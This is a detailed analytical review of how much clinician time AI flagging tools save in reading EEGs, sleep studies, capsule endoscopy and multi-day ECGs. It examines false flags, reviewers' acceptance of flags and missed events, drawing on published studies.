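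The claimed saving also depends on how long manual reading takes. A 50-fold to 75-fold reduction to 2.4 minutes implies a manual reading time of two to three hours. Cleveland Clinic's figure of up to two hours for the technologist's reading supports only the lower end. The team seems to have assumed a typical reading time instead of timing a manual reading of the same 100 recordings, since the reduction is given as a range and not a single ratio.

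All the timings come from one expert at one centre, so they give little information about how much reading speed varies between people. Ma and colleagues raise the same concern about reproducibility.

Other EEG detectors may produce longer lists. Ma and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues tested a detector that also uses synchronised video on 377 hours of recordings from 149 patients at three centres. At 80% sensitivity, it raised 0.16 to 0.31 false flags per minute, or about 10 to 19 per hour. At that rate, a 20.6-hour recording, the average length in the ambulatory test, would produce about 200 to 380 false flags, plus any true ones. The comparison is loose because the patients and scoring rules differed. Adding the video removed 24% of the false flags at 95% sensitivity, which reduces N in the time model without changing reading speed.

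The EEG vendor Natus also advertises time savings. Its *Efficiency advantages of neuro AI technology for EEG* claims that properly trained networks "can significantly reduce the time" that care teams spend on long-term, ambulatory and routine EEGs. Natus's statement that the tools "are expected to reduce time" is a forecast, and only a timed comparison on the same recordings would support it.

### Overnight video

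Nelli, the camera system, leaves far more for people to review. A 2022 study tested it on 40 consecutive patients with nocturnal motor seizures who were in hospital for long-term video-EEG monitoring. The algorithm selected periods that might matter, and experts watched them and classified the seizures.

The algorithm cut 1,874 hours of recording to about 262 hours (14%), or from 47 to 6.6 hours of video per patient. The 14% measures how much video is left to review, not how long the review takes. An expert watching at four times normal speed would need about 1.6 hours per patient, but few clinics would watch all 47 hours in real time without the tool either. The reduction in working time could therefore be much smaller than 86%.

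Agreement between the experts' classifications from video and those from full video-EEG monitoring was only fair (chance-corrected coefficient 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.47). The experts correctly identified all the tonic-clonic and clonic seizures, which involve obvious convulsive movement, and 82% of focal motor seizures, which start in one part of the brain. Their accuracy was low for seizures with subtle movements. The time saving is therefore most useful when the clinical question is whether a patient has major convulsions at night. Every patient in the test was already known to have motor seizures, so the test provides little evidence about how much video experts would need to review for people who have none.

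### Sleep staging

Sleep-staging software labels all 960 epochs of an eight-hour night, so the reviewer can save time only by leaving some labels unchecked. In 2024, researchers estimated how many epochs a physician would have to check. They used U-Sleep, a sleep-staging neural network that they trained on 19,578 recordings and then refined on the archive of University Hospital Bern. A second, smaller network estimated the probability U-Sleep had given to the stage a human scorer would choose. Epochs with a low estimate went to the physician.

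Without any review, U-Sleep agreed with human scorers at a kappa of 0.76 on recordings that more than 50 physicians had scored. On two other sets, each scored by a single senior physician whose scoring was not used to train it, kappa was 0.79 and 0.74. Raising kappa to 0.90 required reviewing about 26% of epochs in the first set, 19% in the second and 29% in the third, so sets with higher initial agreement needed less review.

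For an eight-hour night, 19% to 29% is 180 to 278 epochs. Staging the whole night manually in two hours means spending 7.5 seconds per epoch, and at that speed the review would take 23 to 35 minutes. It would probably take longer, because the uncertain epochs are harder to stage and the reviewer also has to look at the epochs around them. At 15 seconds per epoch, it would take 45 to 70 minutes.

Higher agreement takes more review time. To catch at least 90% of U-Sleep's errors, the physician would have to check just under half of all epochs, and catching 95% would mean checking almost 60%. The confidence estimate clearly helps, since checking a random half of the night would catch only half the errors. But most of the labels checked would still be correct. If one label in five is wrong, a physician who checks half the night, or 480 epochs, would change about 173 labels and confirm the other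 307.

The researchers also found that a fixed confidence threshold worked better than sending the same percentage of every night for review. With a fixed threshold, the reviewer gets more epochs from a difficult night than from an easy one, so the time saved is hard to predict for any one patient. Among 76 children under six, U-Sleep's kappa before review was only 0.59, so their recordings would probably need more checking.

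The researchers simulated the review by replacing each flagged label with the physician's original one, so nobody re-read the recordings. Reviewing every epoch this way would produce perfect agreement, but real scorers do not always repeat their own decisions. A physician who sees the software's suggestion first may also accept an error that they would not have made alone. The simulation measures how many epochs need checking, and the minutes above are extrapolated from that.

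It also covers only the sleep stages and leaves out the time for marking and checking everything else in a sleep study. The section on trust describes a study that timed sleep technologists using a scoring platform.

### Capsule endoscopy, the best-tested comparison

Researchers have timed flag-only reading most thoroughly in capsule endoscopy. These videos run for hours during the day rather than overnight, but the problem is similar because a lesion may appear in only a few of tens of thousands of images.

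In *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024) tested ProScan at 14 European centres. ProScan hides every image it classifies as normal and plays the rest as a shortened video, with a box around each suspected lesion. In *Diagnostic accuracy of CADe-assisted reading versus clinician reading for polyp detection*, Lei, Parsons and colleagues (2025) report on CESCAIL, a study of colon capsules at 14 UK centres. Mushtaq and colleagues tested a capsule with a camera at each end at two UK centres.

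| | Small bowel bleeding (2024) | Colon polyps (2025) | All small bowel indications (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 133 | 673 | 242 |
| Recruitment | 2021 | 2021–2024 | 2023 |
| Mean minutes without the tool | 33.7 | 47.3 | 38.1 |
| Mean minutes with the tool | 3.8 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Minutes saved | 29.9 | 38.6 | 19.8 |
| Reduction | 8.9-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.1-fold |

The tools saved a lot of time in all three studies. The two small bowel studies also show that the fraction of images left for review can be a misleading guide to the time saved. In the study by Spada and colleagues, the mean number of images fell 24-fold, from 28,810 to 1,199, but reading time for the whole digestive tract fell only sevenfold, from 43.5 to 6.0 minutes. Readers watched the full video of the small bowel at 10 frames per second and the shortened one at 2 to 5, because they could miss a lesion at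 a higher speed.

Mushtaq and colleagues found the same pattern, with the number of images falling about sixfold but reading time only twofold. Readers could view the full video at up to 20 frames per second and the shortened one at up to 10. The tool left about 16% of the images, compared with 4% in the European study, which helps to explain the smaller time saving. The paper reports means of 96,700 and 15,364 images but gives the difference as 75,336 instead of 81,336.

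The time saved also depends on how long reading takes without the tool. An earlier retrospective study of ProScan, which Spada and colleagues cite, reported a fall from 96.6 to 5.9 minutes, or 16-fold. The time with the tool was close to the 6.0 minutes that the European readers needed for the whole tract, so most of the difference between 16-fold and sevenfold comes from slower unaided reading in the earlier study. Across six studies of commercial small bowel software, five of them retrospective, mean reading time was 56.7 minutes without the tool and 4.7 with it.

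The three studies suggest that readers using the tools found at least as much while reading faster. In the European study, which judged readers against a board of experts, readers using the tool identified 98 of 105 patients with potentially bleeding lesions, compared with 83 without it. In all seven patients missed with the tool, ProScan had included the lesion in the shortened video, but the reader overlooked it.

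In CESCAIL, accuracy for polyps that needed a follow-up procedure was 0.96 with the tool and 0.91 without. All the European readers and all those in the study by Mushtaq and colleagues had read at least 500 capsules, so the results may not apply to beginners.

On figures corrected from their own counts, Mushtaq and colleagues' tool raised sensitivity from 85% to 95% and made no difference to specificity. Their paper instead reports that specificity rose from 85.3% to 96.5% and sensitivity barely changed. The experts found a diagnostic lesion in 128 patients, and unaided readers missed 19 of them, so the readers' sensitivity was 85.2%, not the published 96.5%. Those readers diagnosed 113 patients, four of them falsely, so their specificity was 110 of 114, or 96.5%. The published sensitivity and specificity for unaided reading appear to have been swapped with the predictive values.

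### What the stopwatch left out

Spada and colleagues timed readers while they watched the video and clicked on findings, but not while they labelled the findings afterwards. Mushtaq and colleagues also timed only active viewing, excluding annotation and the marking of anatomical landmarks. Neither study timed the whole job from opening the file to finishing the report.

Including labelling and reporting would make the ratios much smaller. If that work takes ten minutes per video with or without the tool, the reductions in the table would drop from 8.9-fold to 3.2-fold in the European study, from 5.4-fold to 3.1-fold in CESCAIL if its figures also leave it out, and from 2.1-fold to 1.7-fold in the two-centre study. The minutes saved would stay the same, so they are the better figure for a department planning its staffing, as long as the tool doesn't add work elsewhere.

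CESCAIL added a step, in which a pre-reader reviewed the video with the software's help before a clinician validated the result. Lei and colleagues report a reduction in clinician reading time, so the 8.7 minutes may not include the pre-reader's work. If that work is excluded, total staff time still falls unless the pre-reader needs more than 38.6 minutes, but the saving could be much smaller than 5.4-fold. A hospital might welcome the change even without a large overall saving, because it moves work from scarce clinicians to other staff.

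Technical failures also add reading time. The European study excluded one of its 137 enrolled patients from the analysis because ProScan failed. A clinic would have to read that video in full. One failure in 137 has little effect on the average reading time, but a system that often failed would require staff to be available for full readings.

### Blinding and company ties

Readers can always tell whether a tool has shortened the video, so those who expect it to be faster may work faster. In the European study, a reader at another centre did the second reading without knowing the first result, so memory could not speed it up. But this meant that different people read the same patient's video in the two arms. The first reader also had access to the patient's full clinical history, which takes time to consult and may help with the diagnosis.

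Mushtaq and colleagues had the same readers watch each video twice, first in full and then with the tool, a few weeks to months apart. This compares each reader with themselves, but a reader might remember a striking lesion and go through the second video more quickly. The team shuffled the cases for the second round and acknowledges that some recall bias may remain. In both studies, the reading with the tool came second. Reversing the order for half the videos would have been a simple way to separate the effect of the tool from that of practice.

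The manufacturers supplied equipment or software for both small bowel studies. Several researchers on the European study had received travel support or fees from the company that sells ProScan, including members of the board that judged the disputed findings. According to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis. The manufacturer in the two-centre study had no access to the data. These ties are a greater concern for the judgements about lesions than for the measured reading times.

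### Who pays for extra findings

A tool that finds more can create work for other departments. In CESCAIL, readers reported polyps in 475 of 673 patients with the tool and 428 without it. The tool helped most with polyps smaller than 10 mm, especially hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. It made no significant difference for polyps of 10 mm or more.

Some of these findings need no further action. Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, class a small hyperplastic polyp in the left colon as non-significant, so the patient returns to ordinary screening. An adenoma of 10 mm or more, which can turn into cancer, needs removal and usually another examination after three years. But a capsule can't take a biopsy, so the reader has to judge the polyp's type from its appearance. Doubtful cases are likely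 to lead to a colonoscopy.

The follow-up would probably take less time than the tool saved. At 38.6 minutes per video, the tool saved about 433 hours of clinician reading across the 673 patients. If all 47 additional patients had a colonoscopy, and each took an hour of a specialist's time, that would add 47 hours of work. However, the capsule readers would save the time, and the endoscopy unit would do the extra work. The patients would have to go through bowel preparation, lose a day and accept the small risk of the procedure, though some would benefit from having a polyp removed early.

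Most of the extra findings in the European study were also less serious. Readers reported 212 lesions with a moderate potential to bleed when they used the tool, compared with 138 without it. For lesions with a high potential to bleed, the counts were 108 and 98. The classification counts small red spots as moderate, although Spada and colleagues note that specialists now consider them clinically irrelevant. The researchers did not follow patients' outcomes, so it isn't known whether the additional lesions changed anyone's treatment.

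### Whether saved minutes become more recordings

Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that shorter reading times could let clinics read more capsules and reduce costs, but neither they nor Spada and colleagues measured either effect. Both teams timed single videos, and a department's output depends on more than reading speed.

In the time model, each EEG recording takes staff 135 minutes, so they can finish fewer than two in four hours. With flag-only review at ten seconds per flag, they could finish six. But the tool shortens only the technologist's two hours, not the physician's 15 minutes. A hospital that is short of technologists could therefore report more recordings, while one with a queue for the neurologist would gain little. Neither could report more than its beds, recording equipment and staff for attaching electrodes allow.

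Reading more recordings could also bring back fatigue. Six recordings with 146 flags each would mean 876 decisions in four hours, most of them probably about false flags. The evidence that readers tire after one capsule video comes from full-length reading, and it isn't clear how quickly they would tire when reviewing short clips. A trial would have to measure reviewers' speed and accuracy over whole working days to find out.

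Triantafyllou and colleagues list shorter reading time and a low burden of false positives as separate targets for AI in colon capsule endoscopy. They describe these targets as research benchmarks and acknowledge that robust evidence specific to colon capsules is limited. They want future systems tested prospectively on full videos and validated outside the centres that developed them. Three CESCAIL authors also signed this statement, a year after publishing the 5.4-fold reduction. Ma and colleagues similarly want prospective comparisons of semi-automated EEG review with usual care.

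## False flags and the errors they pass to the reviewer

A tool with a low threshold sends the reviewer many flags that contain no event. The usual argument for accepting them runs as follows:

1. A false flag costs only the few seconds needed to reject it.
2. The reviewer can tell a false flag from a true one.
3. The reviewer will accept a true flag when it appears.
4. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the errors in the final report.

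The tool's own accuracy figures can't settle the matter, because the argument depends on what the reviewer does with the flags.

### Final recall

In flag-only review, an event reaches the report only if the tool flags it and the reviewer accepts the flag:

final recall = tool's recall × share of true flags the reviewer accepts

If the tool's recall is 0.90 and the reviewer accepts 95% of true flags, final recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Suppose the clinic lowers the threshold until the tool's recall is 0.99, and acceptance drops to 80% because the reviewer has far more false flags to go through. Final recall falls to 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79, so the report misses more events. The lower threshold helps only if acceptance stays above 0.855/0.99, or about 86%.

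A lower threshold can reduce the share of flagged real events that the reviewer accepts without reducing final recall. The extra events it catches have low scores and may be hard to recognise. If the reviewer accepted only half of them but still accepted 95% of the others, final recall would rise from 0.855 to 0.90. Final recall can fall only if the additional false flags also make the reviewer worse at judging the events that the tool was already catching.

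### Three EEG programs before and after human review

In *Accurate identification of EEG recordings with interictal epileptiform discharges*, Kural, Jing and colleagues (2022) measured both parts of the formula, though on routine 20-minute EEGs rather than overnight ones. They used recordings from 30 people with epilepsy and 30 whose attacks had another cause, such as fainting or a sleep disorder. The diagnosis came from video-EEG of a typical attack, so it didn't depend on anyone's reading of the discharges. To make the task hard, the team chose only recordings with sharp waveforms, epileptic or not.

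Three specialists reviewed only the waveforms each program had flagged, which the software had sorted into groups. They applied six published criteria for an epileptic discharge and decided by majority. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Encevis | Persyst | SpikeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy recordings correctly flagged by the program, of 30 | 29 | 30 | 20 |
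| Still positive after human review | 28 | 23 | 17 |
| Share accepted | 97% | 77% | 85% |
| Other recordings wrongly flagged by the program, of 30 | 25 | 29 | 11 |
| Still positive after human review | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean review time per recording, seconds | 118 | 59 | 14 |

Persyst had the highest recall on its own, but Encevis had the highest after human review. Choosing Persyst for its recall before review would have meant missing five more people with epilepsy. That difference is uncertain because the study had only 30 patients, and two of its nine authors work for the company that makes Encevis.

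The results don't show that false flags caused the lower acceptance. SpikeNet wrongly flagged the fewest recordings, yet reviewers accepted a smaller share of its true flags than of Encevis's. Kural and colleagues partly blame SpikeNet's display, which left out the electrodes low on the sides of the head and had no scalp voltage maps. Persyst's display had both, so its larger loss needs another explanation.

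The study better supports the claim that reviewers can recognise false flags. They cleared 23 of Encevis's 25 wrongly flagged recordings, 28 of Persyst's 29 and 10 of SpikeNet's 11. When the same specialists read the whole recordings without software, they wrongly marked eight of the 30 as positive. Some of that improvement may come from the six criteria, because the specialists used their own judgement in the unaided reading.

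### The cost of rejecting a flag

Radiology has better data on how much time flags add, because hospitals have used computer marks on screening mammograms for many years. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, analysed 1,832 mammograms that ten radiologists had read in ordinary practice. Each additional mark lengthened the median reading time by 4.35%, or about five seconds on a two-minute reading, although they had expected radiologists to disregard the marks when there were many.

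At that rate, ten marks would add about 64 seconds to the two minutes. Half of the mammograms had two marks or fewer, so the figure is less reliable for large numbers of marks. The team also could not tell whether radiologists spent the extra time on the marks. A complicated image might attract more marks and take longer to read, although the analysis adjusted for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's conclusion.

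Five seconds is little time to spend on one flag, which supports the argument for a low threshold. False flags would do more harm if they affected the reviewer's later decisions.

### Why reviewers miss rare events

People miss more targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. They also demand more evidence before they report a target.

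Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a breast-screening clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, so that about 1% of cases contained cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

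The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would make the result harder to explain without prevalence. They also found fewer false alarms at low prevalence (20% against 27%). The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people demand more evidence when targets are rare.

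When reviewers see only the flagged parts of a recording, the prevalence of true events in what they see equals the tool's precision. Even a lenient tool usually raises this prevalence well above the rate in the whole recording, which should help reviewers. Lowering the threshold reduces it, from 49% to 4% in the invented night from an earlier section.

The laboratory miss rates give a rough idea of how false flags could affect final recall, which is the tool's recall multiplied by the share of correctly flagged events that the reviewer accepts. A tool with 0.90 recall and 50% precision would give 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.84. At 0.99 recall and 10% precision, final recall would be 0.99 × 0.84 = 0.83, so the extra flags would not improve it. Perfect recall at 1% precision would give 0.70. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because a flag shows the reviewer where to look and makes them less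 likely to stop searching too early. The reviewer could still demand too much evidence before accepting a flag.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport security officers and drivers among those affected. None of this evidence comes from people reading EEGs or sleep studies.

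### What repeated false alarms do

Bedside monitors provide evidence from physiological signals, although their alarms sound in real time and flags are read later. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, over 80% of which require no action. Alarm fatigue means that staff become desensitised to these alarms and respond late or not at all.

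AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a study in a children's hospital where nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond to alarms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms, or 0.4%, required action. An earlier video study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, found that nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had recently set off more needless alarms. The nurses may have become desensitised, or may have known which patients were stable.

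In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, observers saw nurses change the alarm limits or switch alarms off to reduce the beeping. A reviewer with an adjustable flagging tool could similarly raise its threshold, which would lower recall below the level the clinic had planned for.

Alarm fatigue probably affects live monitoring more than next-day reading. A nurse who responds late may be busy with another patient, while a reviewer has set time aside for the flags. The monitoring studies measured response delay, so they don't show how often someone looked at a genuine alarm and judged it false.

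### Correct marks that reviewers reject

Mammography studies measured that kind of error directly. In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), eight radiologists read 300 mammograms, 66 of which contained a cancer that someone had missed in practice. On average, they ignored 71% of the correct computer prompts. They therefore accepted only 29%, far below the 86% needed in the example above, but the researchers had deliberately chosen cancers that were easy to miss.

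Readers rejected fewer correct marks in other studies. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%) on chest X-rays, and 25 of those 32 were on nodules that were hard to see. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* describes a screening trial with 201 cancers. Readers recalled 160 of the women and ignored a correct mark in 16 cases. The investigators found no obvious pattern in what readers ignored.

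Radiologists reject most marks for good reason. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which they rejected 97.4% of them. Nishikawa and colleagues suggested that a program with many false marks and few useful ones makes it hard for radiologists to gain confidence, as Health Imaging's *AJR* reports. Together with the reading times from Schwartz and colleagues, this evidence suggests that radiologists often look at a correct mark and still reject it, an error that a tool can't prevent by raising its recall.

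These readers could see the whole image, but in flag-only review a reviewer may see only a short clip. A two-second slice can't show the gradual evolution that identifies some seizures, and the expert in the ambulatory EEG test spent only about one second on each slice. No study described here tested how clip length or time per flag affects the number of true flags reviewers accept, so the size of either effect is unknown.

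### False flags that reviewers accept

A reviewer can also accept a false flag as a real event. If this happens with 1% of false flags and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 10% with ten false flags and 63% with 100. If the clinical question is whether the recording contains any epileptic discharge, one wrong acceptance gives the wrong answer for a recording that has none.

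Accuracy measured slice by slice can hide the effect of a false flag on the whole recording. Kural and colleagues give the example of a 20-minute EEG cut into 600 two-second slices, with one false detection. Specificity by slice is above 99%, but the recording wrongly counts as showing signs of epilepsy.

They describe overinterpretation of sharp waveforms as the most common cause of epilepsy misdiagnosis, and say that about a third of patients referred to epilepsy centres for drug-resistant seizures don't have epilepsy. A wrong diagnosis can lead to unnecessary medication and limits on driving and work, while the real cause goes untreated. The team therefore aimed for a specificity above 90%, which the reviewers reached with all three programs.

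The same harm appears in mammography screening. With computer marks, the radiologists studied by Nishikawa and colleagues increased their sensitivity by 9.9% and their callback rate by 12.1%. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) cite evidence that incorrect marks increase false alarms. They also note that women recalled because of a false alarm can suffer distress and are more likely to delay or skip later screening.

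Reviewers who dismiss true flags need the opposite correction from those who accept false ones. Telling reviewers to be stricter reduces how often they accept false flags but may also make them dismiss more true ones, so a trial of a flagging tool should report both errors.

### An overnight setting that missed no seizures

*Bedside to Bytes* (Lau, Sumaquero and Graber, 2025) gives early results from Stanford Hospital, where staff use the rapid-EEG program Clarity to help decide what care a patient needs. Clarity calculates seizure burden, the share of ten-second slices in each five-minute stretch that contain seizure activity. The overnight analysis counted a detection when seizure burden exceeded 3.33%, or one slice in 30, which is ten seconds of suspected seizure in five minutes.

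Of 52 recordings, 16 were made overnight and lasted 321 minutes on average. In these, Clarity's sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 46.15%, compared with the final reading by two epilepsy specialists. That specificity corresponds to Clarity correctly leaving six of the 13 recordings without seizures unflagged. It therefore flagged all three recordings with seizures and seven without, so three in ten alerts were correct.

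The system also highlights stretches that deserve a closer look. Within the detected segments, these highlights had 100% sensitivity and 28.57% specificity. That specificity is consistent with the highlights clearing two of the seven false alerts, which would have left staff to check the other five.

The 100% sensitivity is very weak evidence, because detecting three seizures out of three is compatible with a true recall as low as 29%. Lau and colleagues presented these preliminary findings at a conference while still collecting data. Still, the results show that a setting that appears to miss nothing can produce alerts on more than half of the seizure-free recordings.

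The percentages also imply that staff moved about seven of the 16 patients to conventional EEG. It isn't clear how many of these moves followed a false alert. Some patients needed video because doctors suspected a functional disorder, in which attacks resemble epilepsy but have another cause. Staff moved others because of their clinical history or abnormal findings. Attributing all seven moves to false flags would therefore overstate their effect.

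### Flags that experts dispute

Some flags count as false only because experts disagree. Scheuer, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Seizure Detection*, asked three specialists to independently mark every seizure in 120 long EEGs, 2,805 hours in total. Each specialist spent about 68 hours on this. Of the 411 seizures they marked, 133 (32%) were marked by all three, 68 (17%) by two, and 210 (51%) by only one. On average, a specialist marked 77% of the seizures that a colleague had marked.

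The false flag rate therefore depends considerably on the reference standard. Suppose a tool flagged exactly the 411 seizures that at least one specialist had marked. If a seizure needed two votes to count, 210 of those flags would be false, or 1.8 per day. If it needed three, the rate would be 2.4 per day.

Persyst partly funded the study and employs two of its authors. Low agreement among experts makes seizure-detection software look better by comparison, so independent results matter. Scheuer and colleagues cite a study by Tu and colleagues of 50 intensive-care EEGs, in which readers agreed on about 70% of seizures. Agreement was 76% for clear-cut seizures but 35% for those readers considered equivocal.

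Both figures may be higher than in everyday practice. The specialists in the Persyst study had no time limit, knew that others would compare their marks, and had worked together for years. Most of the patients had seizures that a clinician had already identified.

Disputed events also limit the share of true flags a reviewer will accept. A flag could correct the error if a tired specialist failed to mark a seizure, but it might make no difference if the specialist saw the pattern and decided it wasn't a seizure. Scheuer and colleagues did not separate these two cases, so the 77% can't be used as an acceptance rate for flags.

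Disagreement between specialists explains only some false flags. The older Persyst 13 raised 11.3 false flags per day when measured against the specialists, who averaged between 0.4 and 1.0 when measured against each other. Most of Persyst 13's false flags were therefore probably errors. The newer Persyst 14 averaged 1.0 per day at the setting closest to the specialists' marking style, so a larger share of its false flags could be seizures that specialists disagree about.

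Tosi, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance of a Reduced-Channel Electrographic Seizure Detection Algorithm*, found a similar gap in 60 recordings averaging 67 hours. Their wearable system, which uses only four EEG channels, raised 4.8 false flags per day when judged against the experts, who raised 0.15 to 0.80 when judged against each other. The researchers all work for the manufacturer, which has no obvious reason to overstate its product's false flags.

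### Grouping, ranking and showing context

Developers can reduce the burden of false flags without raising the threshold, for example by grouping similar flags, as Persyst does. Kural and colleagues point out that a reviewer doesn't need to inspect every example in a group, which saves the most time on long recordings. In *Feasibility of high‐density electric source imaging in the presurgical workflow*, the software also sorted the groups by the number of detections in each.

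If the software puts a few true discharges in a group that is mostly muscle artefact, the reviewer may reject the whole group at once. Sorting the groups by size could also leave a single unusual event near the end of the list, after the reviewer has rejected many others.

Ranking flags by the tool's confidence puts those most likely to be correct first. Lodder and van Putten (2014), in *A Self-Adapting System for the Automated Detection of Inter-Ictal Epileptiform Discharges*, select the ten candidates with the highest certainty for review. Ten may be enough to decide whether a recording contains epileptic discharges. The method is less suited to finding a single faint seizure, because the limit of ten acts as a threshold and the seizure could rank eleventh.

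Reviewers also need the context around each flag, which Ma and colleagues want displays to provide. In the comparison of three EEG programs, reviewers could change the electrode layout, filters and amplification, but SpikeNet's display lacked some electrodes and the voltage maps. Kural and colleagues say an updated version could easily include both. Repeating the review with the same flags and a display that includes both would show how many of the three epilepsy recordings were lost because of the missing information.

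## Missed events in the part nobody reads

The harm from leaving the unflagged part of a recording unread depends on how many events the tool misses there and whether a person reading it would have found them.

### What each arrangement can still catch

Suppose a set of recordings contains 100 events, and a reviewer working without software finds 80 of them. The tool flags 95, and the same reviewer accepts 95% of those true flags, so about 90 events reach the report in flag-only review. The reviewer cannot find the five unflagged events, however careful they are.

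In full review with marks, the reviewer can also find some of those five. At the unaided rate they would find four, for a total of about 94, assuming they search the unmarked part as carefully as they would without marks.

When the software is a second check, the reader first finds 80 events alone. The software then flags 19 of the remaining 20. If the reader accepts 95% of those flags, the total found is 98. But the reader has already missed these events once and may dismiss them again. If they accept only half of the flags, the total is about 90, no better than flag-only review.

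These totals depend on the software and the reader tending to miss different events. If the five unflagged events are also the hardest for a person to see, full review might find one more event instead of four.

Some clinical research already relies on people reviewing only what an algorithm flags. In the heart-rhythm screening trial *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, an algorithm searched the ECGs and technicians reviewed the findings it flagged. The trial team did not read the recordings again, so an episode the algorithm missed was unlikely to reach the report.

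Reading the same recordings in full and then by flags alone is a direct way to count what flag-only review misses. In *Feasibility of high‐density electric source imaging in the presurgical workflow*, one clinician marked discharges in whole EEGs and, at least six months later, reviewed only a program's detections. This design can reveal discharges that the program missed, but not those that the clinician missed too.

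### An AI alone against 167 technicians

The largest test on long recordings used multi-day ECGs. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025), Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues studied 14,606 US patients whose doctors had ordered heart monitoring between 2016 and 2019. The recordings averaged 14 days and totalled 211,010 days.

In ordinary practice, 167 certified technicians had read these recordings in full, with help from an older algorithm that compares the shapes of heartbeats. The researchers then ran a newer neural-network system, DeepRhythmAI, on the same raw signals with no human review. They therefore compared AI alone with technicians using older software, and did not test technicians using the new AI.

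The main comparison covered five "critical" arrhythmias:

- atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, lasting at least 30 seconds
- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers of the heart, lasting at least 30 seconds
- a pause in the heartbeat of at least 3.5 seconds
- third-degree block, in which no signals pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones, of any length
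- ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially life-threatening rhythm from the lower chambers, lasting at least ten seconds.

A script searched randomly chosen recordings for events that the AI, the technicians or both had marked, and cut out 34-second strips. It took no more than one strip per patient for each method and arrhythmia. Seventeen panels of three experts then labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat, 2,236 of them from critical arrhythmias. The experts did not know how the script had chosen the strips or how either method had classified them.

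The AI's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The table gives misses and precision for each arrhythmia.

| | Missed per 1,000 patients, AI | Missed per 1,000 patients, technicians | Precision, AI | Precision, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.1 | 12.0 | 82% | 89% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 1.6 | 20.6 | 71% | 66% |
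| Pause | 0.0 | 5.6 | 66% | 91% |
| Third-degree block | 0.3 | 3.8 | 51% | 76% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.1 | 2.5 | 27% | 68% |
| All critical arrhythmias | 3.2 | 44.3 | 71% | 83% |

Atrial fibrillation and supraventricular tachycardia made up about three-quarters of the technicians' misses. Missing atrial fibrillation can do serious harm, because a patient at risk of stroke may go without a blood thinner.

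The AI's precision for ventricular tachycardia is low, but its false alarms add little work because the rhythm is rare. For every 1,000 patients, the AI reported it in about 24 and was wrong in 18 of those. The technicians reported it in about seven and were wrong in two, but they missed more than a third of the patients who had it.

Across all five arrhythmias, the AI made about 44 more correct findings per 1,000 patients than the technicians, and about 53 more false ones. The AI had 12 false positives per 1,000 days of recording and the technicians had 5, which works out at one false event in every six 14-day recordings for the AI and one in every 14 for the technicians. The interquartile ranges for the daily rates are very wide, at 6 to 74 for the AI and 2 to 153 for the technicians.

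No physician worked from the AI's reports in this study, so 98.6% is the recall of the AI alone. Final recall would be lower if physicians rejected some true findings along with the false ones. The study also used a lenient definition of a miss. It counted an arrhythmia as missed only if a method found none of its episodes in the whole recording, so finding one episode out of ten was a success. That rule is suitable for diagnosis but would not be for counting breathing pauses.

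### Fourteen times or seventeen times

In the main analysis, technicians were 14.1 times as likely as the AI to miss a critical arrhythmia (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.0). Johnson and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis to check whether the result held under a different definition of a miss. They no longer counted cases where a method labelled one critical arrhythmia as another, since the physician would still have seen it. Misses fell to 2.3 per 1,000 patients for the AI and 39.4 for the technicians, a ratio of 16.9.

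The announcement by PHRI, the Canadian research institute whose scientists led the study, gives the 14-fold figure. The paper's discussion gives 17, as does *Artificial Intelligence for Direct-To-Physician Reporting of Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (2025), a blog post by Johnson and three co-authors. The 14-fold figure is better to quote because it comes from the main analysis. The false-positive rates of 12 and 5 come from the more forgiving analysis.

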